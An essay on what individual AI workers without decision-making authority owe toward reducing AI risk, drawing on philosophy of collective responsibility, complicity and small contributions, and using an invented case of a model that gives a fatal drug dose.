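# The responsibility of individuals to help reduce AI risk when they do not lead

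## What does the argument claim, and whom does it address?

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause serious harm, from present injuries to individuals up to human extinction. Many people work on reducing it, but few of them hold leading roles, with the authority to decide what companies build and release or what governments and donors regulate and fund. What the others owe is an ethical question, mostly about responsibility in large groups. A common answer is that they should still do what they can.

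People who do not lead can do their own work but do not control what others decide or find. A safety researcher at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) may discover that a model misleads its users and write this up for colleagues, but the chief executive and the board decide whether to sell the model. An engineer at the same company keeps the training runs going but did not choose to start them. An evaluator, perhaps at an outside institute, tests a model for dangerous abilities and gives the report to people who may release the model anyway. A policy analyst drafts a memo about a bill that legislators will vote on. An operations manager recruits and pays all of these people but has no say over what they find.

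Authority comes in degrees. Researchers often choose some of their own experiments, and an engineer can refuse a task. Still, people who do not lead far outnumber those who do. Conn (2025), in *The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, puts attendance at the major technical AI conferences of 2024 at more than 73,000, a small fraction of the millions who work on AI worldwide. Andy Matuschak (2023), a software designer who moved in the same circles as the people who make the decisions, described them in *Ethics of AI-based invention* as a small and insular group, mostly in San Francisco. His description is an impression rather than a count.

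### The argument in steps

1. AI systems may cause serious harm, or already do.
2. Preventing that harm takes contributions from many people, most of them without a leading role.
3. This particular person can make one of those contributions at a reasonable cost.
4. Having no authority over the decisions does not cancel a duty to help.
5. So this person should do what they can.

Premise 3 covers only contributions at a reasonable cost, so "what they can" in the conclusion means those contributions, not everything within their power.

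The premises can fail separately. Premise 2 raises the puzzle of how one person can be responsible for something that thousands bring about, and the premise matters much less if the outcome would be nearly the same without that person. Whether the sacrifice in premise 3 is reasonable depends on how much morality can require of someone when others do too little, and on whether any useful work can be done without authority. Premise 4 is disputed from two sides. Some people think that those who decide should carry the whole burden, while believers in "heroic responsibility" think each person should treat the entire outcome as their own to secure. Someone who accepts all four premises must then work out what follows in a given job: whether they may work for a frontier developer at all, when they must speak up, and what colleagues could get done together.

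The argument also has a gap just before its conclusion. Premise 4 removes lack of authority as an excuse, but it doesn't create a duty to help. A passer-by who learns that he doesn't have to be a lifeguard to rescue a swimmer can no longer excuse himself by saying he isn't one, but this doesn't show that he must attempt the rescue. The argument still needs a source for the duty, and there are at least three candidates: general beneficence, a professional role, and citizenship.

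### How likely the harm has to be

The harm in premise 1 need not be probable. People who reason about such cases mostly use expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. A 5% chance that 1,000 people die, with a 95% chance that nobody does, comes to 50 expected deaths. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to try to get AI paused. Her case, in *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024), does not depend on a high estimate, and she complains there that people in AI safety have let their estimates of doom creep upward. But her threshold is for public policy. One person's duty depends on how much that person's own work changes the probability, and the change may be tiny.

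Others reject the emphasis on extinction. In May 2023, AI researchers and industry leaders signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, answered that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They expected negligent or malicious people using AI to do the feared damage long before any rogue system could. They also supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. That supposition was about the systems of spring 2023, so anyone who relies on it now needs fresh evidence. The point about malicious people holds up better because it doesn't depend on predicting when a system could act on its own.

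Lazar and colleagues added a challenge that applies directly to people without a leading role. They argued that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, researchers should stop trying to make those systems safe and call for their elimination. A safety researcher who thinks the danger is that near has to explain why more safety research is the right contribution.

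None of these critics thinks AI is harmless. In *Beware the Squirrel*, excerpted in a *Linkpost* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Verity Harding flatly predicts that superintelligent systems will not cause human extinction, but she calls the AI systems of today and the next decade dangerous. Conn cites work by the International Center for Advocates Against Discrimination, which mapped known AI harms onto ten fundamental human rights. The center found threats to all ten, and well-documented violations of nine of them affecting large groups of people. So a reader who puts the chance of extinction at zero can still accept premise 1 because of present harms alone. But an engineer with that view would choose different work, looking for systems that discriminate against people now and perhaps spending no time on how hypothetical future systems might behave.

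The benefits of the two kinds of work may not simply add up. Lazar and colleagues feared that regulation aimed at future rogue systems would entrench the companies that asked for it, and so worsen what they saw as the more likely danger. Matuschak makes a similar complaint about technical work. Researchers invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences, to make large models do what people want, but the method also made much more capable models possible. Premise 3 therefore has an unstated condition, that the person's contribution must reduce the harm on balance, which isn't always easy to judge from inside a project.

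### Three people on their own part

Nobody seems to have set the argument down whole. Three writers without a leading role come close, and each leaves out a different piece.

Elmore, in *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, fully accepts premise 2. She writes that many people have to do right, that success isn't guaranteed even if they do, and that all any of them can do is "the next right action". She describes the feeling that saving the world is her own job as a delusion of omnipotence that seems like compassion to the person who has it. But she says she acts fundamentally because she wants to, not because she has to, which gives others a reason to join her but hardly amounts to a claim that those who don't are doing wrong.

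A duty is something a person does wrong to leave undone without a good excuse, while a supererogatory act is good to do but not required. *Longtermists should work on AI*, a forum post addressed to people who give great weight to effects on the far future, has "should" in its title but argues for something supererogatory. Its case applies only to readers who want to put impact first, and it allows them to decline for personal reasons, because most people value other things too and changing careers can require great sacrifice. Few would dispute the argument's conclusion if it means only that this work is good to do, but the claim that people have a duty to do it is controversial.

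Conn, who teaches computing ethics at the University of Colorado, Boulder, argues in a piece for Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI harms will eventually need government action. But governments can't keep up, she writes, so for now the responsibility falls by default on the people who develop AI and the people who use it. This is an argument by elimination. If governments are too slow, somebody else had better act, but it doesn't follow that every developer and every user must. Conn moves quickly from individuals to organisations. The two groups she considers best placed are technical associations and, more surprisingly, militaries, which she regards as unusually cautious about deploying systems that might fail. She leaves mostly open what a single engineer owes, apart from supporting such bodies.

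In his working notes *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, Matuschak (2023) says that for years he considered AI risk "someone else's problem", much like nuclear non-proliferation, because it didn't suit his abilities and he had no ideas to offer. When language models became good enough that he began to imagine products built on them, he wondered whether he was now obliged not to build them. That question is about not making things worse, rather than about a duty to help, and most of the finished essay is also about restraint. For instance, he resolves not to work on systems likely to cause meaningful direct job losses.

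Matuschak reaches the positive duty only near the end. He reports knowing many people who have reasoned that AI could do tremendous harm, that they could conceivably help to avert it, and that they must therefore contribute. This is the clearest short version of the argument among the three writers, but he distrusts it. He is wary of any ethics that creates strong obligations to act, he sees plenty of other meaningful things to do, and in years of watching the field he had found no opening that fitted his interests and skills. He then concedes that he won't find such openings without effort, and he spends more time reading and talking about the problem, as a secondary activity. He therefore does roughly what premise 3 would require, even though he resists the principle.

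### Where the duty comes from

Responsibility can be backward-looking, which means being answerable or blameworthy for something that has happened, or forward-looking, which means having a duty to help bring about or prevent something in the future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* connects the two with the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for the ship's safety, so people hold him responsible if it sinks. The argument needs only forward-looking responsibility, so Elmore can consistently insist that the threat of superintelligence is not her fault and keep working against it.

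The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) adds two relevant points. First, whoever caused a harm may not be the one now able to remedy it, so any division of the work has to consider what each agent can do and how much of a burden it would be. Second, a forward-looking responsibility leaves the agent to judge how to reach the result, whereas an obligation names a particular act. That freedom suits a conclusion as loose as "do what they can". However, the entry is concerned with states and corporations, and it describes such an agent as responsible for ensuring that a better state of affairs comes about. No engineer can ensure anything on that scale, so an individual's duty has to be limited to helping.

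General beneficence is the broadest source for such a duty. Under it, people should help others in serious danger when they can do so at a reasonable sacrifice, even if they have no special tie to the victims or to the cause of the danger. This applies to operations managers as much as to researchers. Abdul Aal, whose career has been in talent and operations, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about realising that contributing to AI safety would not require reinvention, because growing organisations need people who understand hiring, incentives and management. Abdul Aal was still trying to enter the field, so the post is better evidence of motive than of results. The weakness of beneficence is that it doesn't single out AI. Malaria also kills people, so someone who gives generously to fight it has a fair reply to anyone who complains that they ignore AI.

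A professional role ties a person's duty to AI much more firmly, though it applies to fewer people. An evaluator who skips a test for dangerous abilities has failed at her own job, and giving to charity doesn't excuse that. Professional bodies have tried to write such duties down, including the Association for Computing Machinery in its code of ethics and the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019). Conn admits that, according to research, people did not use the computing association's code when organisations adopted it passively and in isolation. She replies that the code's promoters did far more than that. This may be true to her experience, but it is unclear how much the extra effort changed. Role duties are also limited, since the operations manager's cover payroll and recruitment, and the engineer's mostly end when she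 resigns.

People have civic duties beyond their jobs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word "responsibility" to late eighteenth-century political debates about governments that answer to the people. A civic duty is one that a person shares with others for a public matter that belongs to them all. If a single billionaire paid for all the safety research anyone could want, the rest of us might have no duty of beneficence left in this area. We would still have a civic duty, because the public would still have had no say in what companies build and at what risk to whom. Matuschak takes this idea from the philosopher John Dewey, who wanted moral decisions to draw on the judgment of the people they affect and wanted the deciders to be accountable to those people. Matuschak found in 2023 that, by this standard, people affected by AI systems had effectively no voice. Lazar and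 colleagues likewise wanted someone to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building godlike AI at all.

Civic duties don't require expertise. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* was written by a maths teacher in Australia, a volunteer and founding director of PauseAI Australia, who had no political connections and began contacting politicians in early 2025. The teacher reports that direct contact works, though a volunteer is not the most impartial judge of that. The teacher concedes that fifty people close to politicians would do far better but, as far as the teacher can tell, those people aren't talking to them about AI risk, so a teacher's attempt is better than nothing. Even so, Australian politicians answer to Australian voters and have little power over a company in California, while the harm, if it comes, may well reach Australia.

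## How can one person be responsible for what thousands bring about?

Premise 2 of the argument was that preventing AI harm takes contributions from many people. Causing such harm usually takes many people too, and each of them can blame the others. This makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem in government, where many officials contribute to a policy.

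An invented case makes the main theories easier to compare. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, and five people each do their own part properly:

- A data worker ranks pairs of answers by written instructions, which favour clear and confident ones.
- A training engineer trains the model on those rankings without making a mistake.
- An evaluator runs every test on the agreed list, reports the results accurately and adds that nobody has tested the model's advice on drug doses.
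- A manager reads the report, follows the company's release policy and warns customers in writing to test the model before any medical use.
- A customer, who buys software for a pharmacy chain, has pharmacists check the model's answers to 1,000 common questions. They find the answers good, and he puts the model into the chain's app.

A patient then asks about a rare combination of drugs. The model gives him a wrong dose in its usual confident tone, and he dies.

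### Dividing the blame

In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) holds a person responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions are a cause of it, provided they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson rejects two common alternatives. The first is to blame whoever is at the top. Thompson notes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often ends there. The second is to blame the organisation and nobody in it, which makes all its members equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each one did.

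If the outcome is the patient's death, all five people are among its causes and nearly all of them can plead ignorance. Thompson advises describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps nobody in particular caused the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when they drilled the well. In the pharmacy case, the narrower outcome is the sale to medical customers of a model that nobody had tested on doses. The data worker and the engineer did not know this. The evaluator knew and said so, but the manager, who also knew, sold the model anyway with a warning.

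The manager can reply that he couldn't foresee what this customer would do, but Thompson doesn't fully accept that excuse. An executive need not foresee a particular person's mistake, but some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them. Checking the common questions and missing the rare ones is surely such a pattern among buyers. The manager did follow the company's policy, though the policy may have been poor. The customer had read the warning and could have guessed that patients would ask about rare combinations.

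Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that people often confuse: a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. On Thompson's criteria, responsibility in the pharmacy case is fragmented, though it looks like a void at first, because the manager is responsible for the sale and the customer for the thin test. But Thompson concedes that even after everyone has taken their share of the blame, the harm often exceeds the sum of what the individuals did.

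For that remainder, Thompson proposes that investigators first separate individual errors from defects in the organisation's structure, and then name particular people to monitor the structure and get it changed. If it fails again, everyone will know whom to blame. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands, but he thinks that investigators who avoid naming individuals do worse. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no one and wrote that "information was not shared", so anyone who wanted to redesign the relevant offices could not learn from its report who had failed to share it. At the AI company, Thompson's approach would make a named person responsible for the list of tests, with the power to add drug doses to it.

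Thompson also observes that the people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. People without a leading role will often be among those who know. If they report a defect, they can't make the manager act, but he can no longer claim he didn't know. The evaluator's one sentence about doses removed that excuse, which is why the manager is more responsible than she is.

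Computing adds some excuses of its own. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits them. The first barrier is many hands, and machine learning makes it worse because companies build on models that other companies have trained, so one part of a product may itself be the work of hundreds of people. The second is the bug, an error that programmers present as inevitable. That claim was often a ploy in 1996, but it is more plausible now because a statistical model always makes some errors. If developers promise that a system for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, they can say they expected the mistakes it makes in the other 6% of cases. The pharmacy chain could likewise say it expected some errors like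 the fatal dose.

The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. People say, correctly, that the model gave the wrong dose, but Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Her fourth is ownership without liability, where companies sell software under terms that leave the buyer with the risk, as the manager's written warning may have done. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through a chain of borrowed models as a technical challenge that people can meet. If so, the data worker's instructions and the engineer's training records matter more than either of them might think, because investigators will need both.

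### Taking part without making a difference

Thompson's criteria depend on causes, so the engineer can reply that another engineer would have trained the same model in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently. The philosopher Christopher Kutz denies that this reply excuses anyone, however much or little they contributed.

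Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes Kutz's complicity principle in full. Under this principle, someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong or a harm has to answer for what the other participants do, as well as for their own acts. They also have to answer for what the group does together, whether or not their own part made any difference. Kutz's standard case is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew affected the size of the firestorm, but each airman meant to do his part in the raid, so each can say "we did it".

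What an accountable person owes is less clear. Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, treats intentional participation as a threshold past which a person is accountable "in some form". Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, suggests that the bombers might have owed regret, memory, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany, whereas someone living in Iowa at the time owed none of this.

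Kutz expects employees to describe their work so narrowly that they seem to have no part in the larger project. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe his company also puts them into land mines. He also imagines Miriam, a pacifist whose university lab takes money from the Defense Department for research that will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes no sense apart from the project it serves, and he holds both her and the engineer accountable.

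By the same reasoning, the training engineer is accountable in some form for the patient's death. He meant to help build a model for sale, and the sale led to the harm. He isn't a killer, but he would be wrong to dismiss the death by saying that the training run went as planned. The manager is accountable for the same reason. So is the customer, who joined the project later and certainly intended patients to use the model. The data worker's case is doubtful. If she ranks answers for a contractor who never tells her what the rankings are for, it is hard to find any project that she meant to join.

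Lawson (2013) thinks that Kutz's principle covers too few cases, and argues that people are blameworthy for collective harms insofar as they knowingly participate in them. Knowledge is easier to establish than intention, and on this view employees can't defend themselves by saying they never shared the company's aims. The change makes little difference to the data worker's responsibility, because she knew little about the harm she was contributing to.

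Other philosophers think Kutz dismissed causation too quickly. Unlike the man in Iowa, a bomber whose load did not change the final result was still causally involved in the fire, and perhaps that involvement is what connects him to it. Gardner, a legal philosopher who debated the topic with Kutz at Oxford in 2005, likewise held that accomplices make a difference through what they help others to do. This dispute matters less for the engineer than it may seem, because he both intended to take part and was causally involved.

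In *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz (2010) himself states a more serious limit. The usual basis for his principle is missing when harm comes from many people who act separately, as with pollution. Drivers do not intend to join in a collective act of polluting. Some AI risk arises in a similar way. If several companies each cut their testing short because they fear that the others will release first, their engineers have no joint act to be complicit in. An engineer can be complicit in what her own company does, but on Kutz's principle it is hard to show that she is complicit in the race between companies.

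### An evaluator who joined to prevent harm

The evaluator is the hardest of the five to judge, because she took her job to prevent harm. Kutz could argue, as he does to Miriam, that she intentionally takes part in releasing models, since a company tests a model because it means to sell it and her report is a step towards the sale. But releasing a model is not wrong in itself, and she does not intend to help release an unsafe one. Lawson's version is harsher on her, because she knows better than anyone that some model she has tested will probably hurt somebody. A principle that blames her for knowing about the risks she is paid to find seems too broad, and it needs at least an exception for people whose role is to reduce the harm.

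Pauer-Studer describes Konrad Morgen, who would have claimed that exception. He was a judge in the courts that the SS ran for its own members. From 1943 he investigated embezzlement and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps, often beyond his brief and at considerable personal risk. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders, and he persuaded a court to issue a warrant against Adolf Eichmann, though only for misappropriating diamonds. He was deeply shocked to discover the mass extermination of the Jews, but he never came close to endangering it. Heinrich Himmler allowed Morgen's most notable trial because it would deter camp commandants from corruption.

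Morgen did not intend to take part in the murders, so Kutz's principle does not easily cover him. Pauer-Studer holds him complicit for a different reason. He described himself as a judge, but a judge's work has to aim at justice, and the SS had made justice impossible in its courts. His account of his work was therefore incoherent, and he was in a position to see this. She does not think everyone who works for a harmful organisation is complicit in all it does, since some people stay to subvert it. But she thinks staying can still put their integrity in question.

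The test also applies to AI companies, though none is comparable to the SS. Suppose an evaluator describes herself as a check on what her company releases. Her description is accurate if her results sometimes delay or change a release, even if she loses many of the arguments, but not if her managers would release every model whatever she found. In the pharmacy case, the manager read the evaluator's remark about doses and passed on a version of it, so she is a weak but real check. Evaluators can look for evidence, such as whether a failed test has ever stopped a release and who decides what they may test. An evaluator who concludes that nothing she finds could matter has a reason to leave, and perhaps to tell someone outside.

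Pauer-Studer's test misses some people. An evaluator who claims only to measure what she is told to measure isn't incoherent, even if no one cares about her measurements. Kutz's principle is better here because Miriam can't avoid responsibility under it by describing her job modestly.

### Responsibility without blame

Kutz and Pauer-Studer mainly discuss wrongs already committed, but the argument needs a duty about future harm. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered one in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006). Her main example was clothing from sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt has broken no rule and may never have wronged any particular seamstress, but purchases like hers keep the system going. On Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to a structure with unjust results shares a responsibility to change that structure, which they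 can do only by acting with others.

Young's model doesn't require a joint act, so it can apply to the race between companies, where Kutz's principle doesn't. It also applies to the data worker, who contributes to the industry whether or not anyone tells her what her rankings are for. The model fits AI imperfectly, because Young was writing about injustice and a wrong dose might just be an accident. It fits best when some people choose a risk that others have to bear, as when companies sell general-purpose models before anyone has tested them for the uses customers will find.

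Not everyone has to do the same amount or the same kind of thing. Young gave four parameters for thinking about what a person should do:

- **Power** is the ability to influence the structure. The manager has most of it among the five, and the evaluator has some through what she chooses to report.
- **Privilege** is what a person gains from the structure. A well-paid engineer can give up time or money more easily than a data worker on piece rates.
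- **Interest** is a person's stake in changing things. The manager may have little. The patient's family has a great deal, and Young accepted the awkward result that victims share the responsibility too.
- **Collective ability** is access to groups that can already act together. The pharmacy chain may belong to a trade association that could demand dose tests from every supplier, while a data worker who works alone at home may not know a single colleague.

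These parameters can conflict, as they do for the manager, and Young gave no formula for combining them. They are more useful for choosing what to do than for calculating how much to do. An engineer with little power over releases but many like-minded colleagues would do better to start by working with those colleagues.

Young did not want people to blame each other for failing in this responsibility, because she thought blame makes people defensive and turns their attention to the past. She did allow them to criticise those who do too little. One objection is that a duty is weak if nobody can be blamed for neglecting it. Martha Nussbaum argued in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that if someone has a duty to act this year and does nothing, then next year they will have neglected it, and it is hard to see why they should escape blame.

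Nussbaum seems right, and Young's model can still work with her correction. The engineer isn't to blame for the structure of the industry or for failing to fix it, but he may well be to blame for never raising the problem with colleagues if he understood it and could have done so with little effort or risk.

### Duties of people who have no organisation

If the responsibility is shared, who or what holds it? The people who work on AI do not form one organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether even organised groups can be moral agents apart from their members, and a loose collection of people has no procedure for making decisions.

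Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to act. She imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another, when together they could easily stop the attacker. Held thought that they could be responsible, as a collection, for not doing so, because it is obvious what they should do. She then imagined passers-by who find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him. They can't be faulted for failing to take a particular course of action, because the right one wasn't obvious, but they can be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose one.

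AI risk is much more like the collapsed building than the attack, because few of the proposed steps are obviously right to everyone. Some people who worry about AI risk want a pause, others want more safety research, and others think that discrimination by present systems should come first. But Held's passers-by were a handful of people who could see each other and the victim. Tens of thousands of AI workers in rival companies and several countries cannot quickly discuss what to do, so her conclusion applies more easily to small sets of people, such as the evaluators at one company.

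More recent philosophers disagree about who has the duty. Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), argues that people without any organisation can hold an obligation jointly when each of them has reason to think about the problem in terms of what "we" can do. Stephanie Collins, in *Group Duties* (2019), argues that a group can have duties only if it can make decisions as a group. On her view, everyone else has individual duties, including a duty to respond to what others do in ways that help bring about the result. The two views have similar practical implications, because on both of them each person has to do something about coordination. Collins's view is easier to defend because it doesn't require a crowd to have a duty.

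People who cannot prevent a harm alone can have a duty to organise. Suppose that evaluators at six companies could agree on a standard test for drug doses, and that managers would find it hard to sell a model for medical use without it. No single evaluator can create a standard and no existing body is going to write one, but the evaluators could set up a working group with modest effort from each. If each evaluator has a duty to help prevent serious harm when doing so doesn't demand too much, and can help in this way only through a group, then each has a duty to take the first steps towards forming the group. Writing to the other evaluators might be enough to start with.

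The duty depends on how the others respond. If the other evaluators never answer, or their employers forbid them to discuss the tests, the one who wrote has done that part of her duty and may have to look for another. The duty also depends on whether the group is worth forming, which is often uncertain beforehand. The argument therefore supports a duty to try, and someone who honestly tried and failed has not neglected it.

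### Where practitioners place the responsibility

Interview studies from before 2025 are now dated, but they suggest how people who build AI have thought about their own part. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies, including a vehicle maker and a small healthcare firm. The sample is too small to support percentages, but all six agreed that it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, and all six said that their AI development practices did not do so. The healthcare respondent said that the firm thought about ethics even less because strict regulations already settled such matters.

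In *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020), Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia about responsibility. The practitioners accepted some responsibility, though they saw it as constrained. They attributed the rest to the powerful bodies that set the terms of their work, to the users of the finished products and to AI systems that develop beyond their makers' control. Blaming the systems is very close to the scapegoating that Nissenbaum described.

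David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. They asked about the questions in responsible AI guidelines for engineers, such as how a system might cause harm. Many of the engineers did not think it was their job, or within their ability, to answer these questions. They worked on modules and tended to see the harm as a matter for the person before or after them in the chain. In the pharmacy case, each of the five could have sincerely said the same, and the question about doses would have reached the patient unanswered.

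Ethical guidelines for AI may have been part of the problem, because an engineer could easily have read several of them without learning what she was supposed to do. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines and found responsibility or a related idea in 60 of them. Only three of the 84 specifically addressed developers or designers, though another 24 were meant for groups such as the issuing organisation's own members or staff.

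Some practitioners have accepted responsibility rather than passing it along. In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, Dent (2018), a researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center, a commercial laboratory, argued that AI researchers have a personal obligation to reflect on their decisions. He reasoned that buyers usually can't assess a system's assumptions, so the burden falls on those who can. He conceded that researchers in companies don't always get to speak to the client, but they can still be open with the colleagues who do. He warned that if researchers never raise the choices they have made, those choices may never come to light.

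## Does a contribution matter if the outcome would barely change without it?

Under Kutz's principle, people can be accountable for a harm that would have happened without them. But a duty to help is harder to defend if helping changes nothing, because the point of helping is to improve something. A policy analyst who expects her memo to change no votes may well wonder why she should write it.

### Counting the miners

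In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that people often misjudge small contributions because of bad arithmetic. The first mistake he describes in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" is crediting each person with an equal share of what a group achieves.

Suppose a hundred miners are trapped by rising floodwater, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise a lift and save them all. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. More people would live if she went, because the other four would save the miners without her and the ten would die if she stayed. Crediting her with an equal share of the hundred lives would wrongly favor staying, since her share would be twenty.

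Now suppose that only four people are available, and that one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred miners is only 25, so if she goes by shares, she will leave and the hundred miners will die. She should obviously stay. Parfit concludes that people should ignore shares and compare what would happen under each option. On this view, each of the four saves a hundred lives with the help of the others.

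A safety researcher on a team of fifty who credits herself with a fiftieth of its success claims too much if the team would have done just as well without her, and far too little if it would have failed without her.

Parfit also objects to ignoring small chances. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans affected, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate's victory would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gives up by voting. He also describes nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. A reactor has many components, and if each has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there will fairly soon be a catastrophe.

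Some effects are certain but tiny. In Parfit's example, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Once a hundred people have poured, no man could notice the effect of one more pint. If effects that nobody notices don't count, the other nine hundred people have no reason to pour, and the men go without nine-tenths of the water. Parfit thinks this conclusion is absurd. He believes that a man's thirst can become slightly less painful even if the man can't tell the difference.

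For readers who doubt that relief can be unnoticeable, Parfit had a second explanation, that each person ought to pour because together they relieve the men's thirst. He later gave this up, writing in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, that "we never need to appeal" to the effects of what people do together (Parfit, 1988). Anyone who says "if we all did our part" to a reluctant colleague is relying on something like the explanation he gave up.

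### Chickens and T-shirts

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tried to show that the effects of single acts are enough. In his main example, a shopper buys a factory-farmed chicken whose suffering is assumed to outweigh the shopper's pleasure in eating it. Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 for every 25 chickens he sells. If customers buy 67 chickens in a day, he orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one customer had stayed away. But if they buy exactly 50 or 75, each of them could have spared 25 chickens by staying away.

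A customer who knows nothing about the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to such a crowd. A 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens has an expected effect of one chicken, the same as if the butcher reordered after every sale. The size of the crate doesn't change this, because a larger crate means a smaller chance of affecting more chickens. If the same reasoning applies to letters about an AI bill, the expected effect of one letter is the average effect of all of them.

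Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies with a story about Richard, who prints cheap paper T-shirts. Richard sells between 14,000 and 16,000 a month and prints 20,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next one. The 18,001st sale would therefore cause him to print 5,000 extra shirts. But a customer who knows Richard's usual sales can be nearly certain that their purchase won't be the one that makes this difference, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar buffers. For instance, shops send unsold meat to dog food plants, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mostly on what their land and money will support.

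Kagan could accept the T-shirt case. He imagines a caller who reliably tells a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, and he agrees that this shopper's purchase harms no chickens. He and Budolfson disagree about how much people usually know. Kagan thinks shoppers know almost nothing about the day's total, while Budolfson thinks they know enough about how markets work to expect their purchase to have no effect.

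Budolfson seems right that the number of participants alone isn't enough to calculate the chance that one contribution will change the outcome. What people know about their situation can raise that chance as well as lower it. An evaluator at a company that has never delayed a release, like Richard's customer, has reason to think the chance is low. But if the release committee has split evenly over the last three models, one more worrying test result is much more likely to matter than the average result.

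### Helping without making a difference

Kagan's calculation works only if there is a threshold, and he argues that there always is one. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which increases the current by an amount that seems too small for the victim to notice. The victim says he feels no pain when no switches are on, and that he is in agony when all of them are. If no single switch changed how he felt, he would give the same answer at every step and still deny any pain at the thousandth. So at least one switch must make a noticeable difference, and since nobody knows which one, each person who flips a switch risks making that difference.

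This resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does, and most people hesitate to say that one particular grain made the difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues against Kagan that in some cases an act has no chance of making a difference. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks that Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument but didn't show his conclusion to be false, and that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case.

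Nefsky's own solution is to deny that helping requires making a difference. She points to people who vote to help elect their candidate, even though they don't expect one ballot to decide the result. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she tries to say when they are right to think their act can help. Some causal contributions don't help because they are superfluous. Roughly, an act can help if, at the time, the outcome might still not come about partly because too few people act in that way. A pint of water therefore helps as long as the men might still go thirsty for lack of pints, but not once the cart is so full that another pint would make it overflow.

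Other philosophers doubt that Nefsky's account works. Fanciullo (2020), in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that it gives the wrong results in some cases, and that it may therefore give us no reason to help in any. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that the account fails Nefsky's own standards for a solution.

Even if we have a reason to help when our help makes no difference, that reason looks weak beside a chance to change something. Suppose one of the people at the water-cart sees a thirsty child nearby who will get no water unless he gives her his pint. If his pint would make no difference to the men, he should surely give it to the child. Such a reason might be enough to answer someone who says there is no point in contributing, but a safety researcher who could instead pay for malaria treatment would want a stronger reason to stay in her job.

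Nefsky thinks that people have an imperfect obligation to help when the outcome would barely change without their contribution, which means that they must help enough of the time but needn't do so at every opportunity. A person who cares about the climate does nothing wrong by driving on one particular Sunday, but may do wrong by driving everywhere for years. On her view, an AI engineer could skip a particular petition but should not ignore every request for help throughout a career.

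### Where AI work has thresholds

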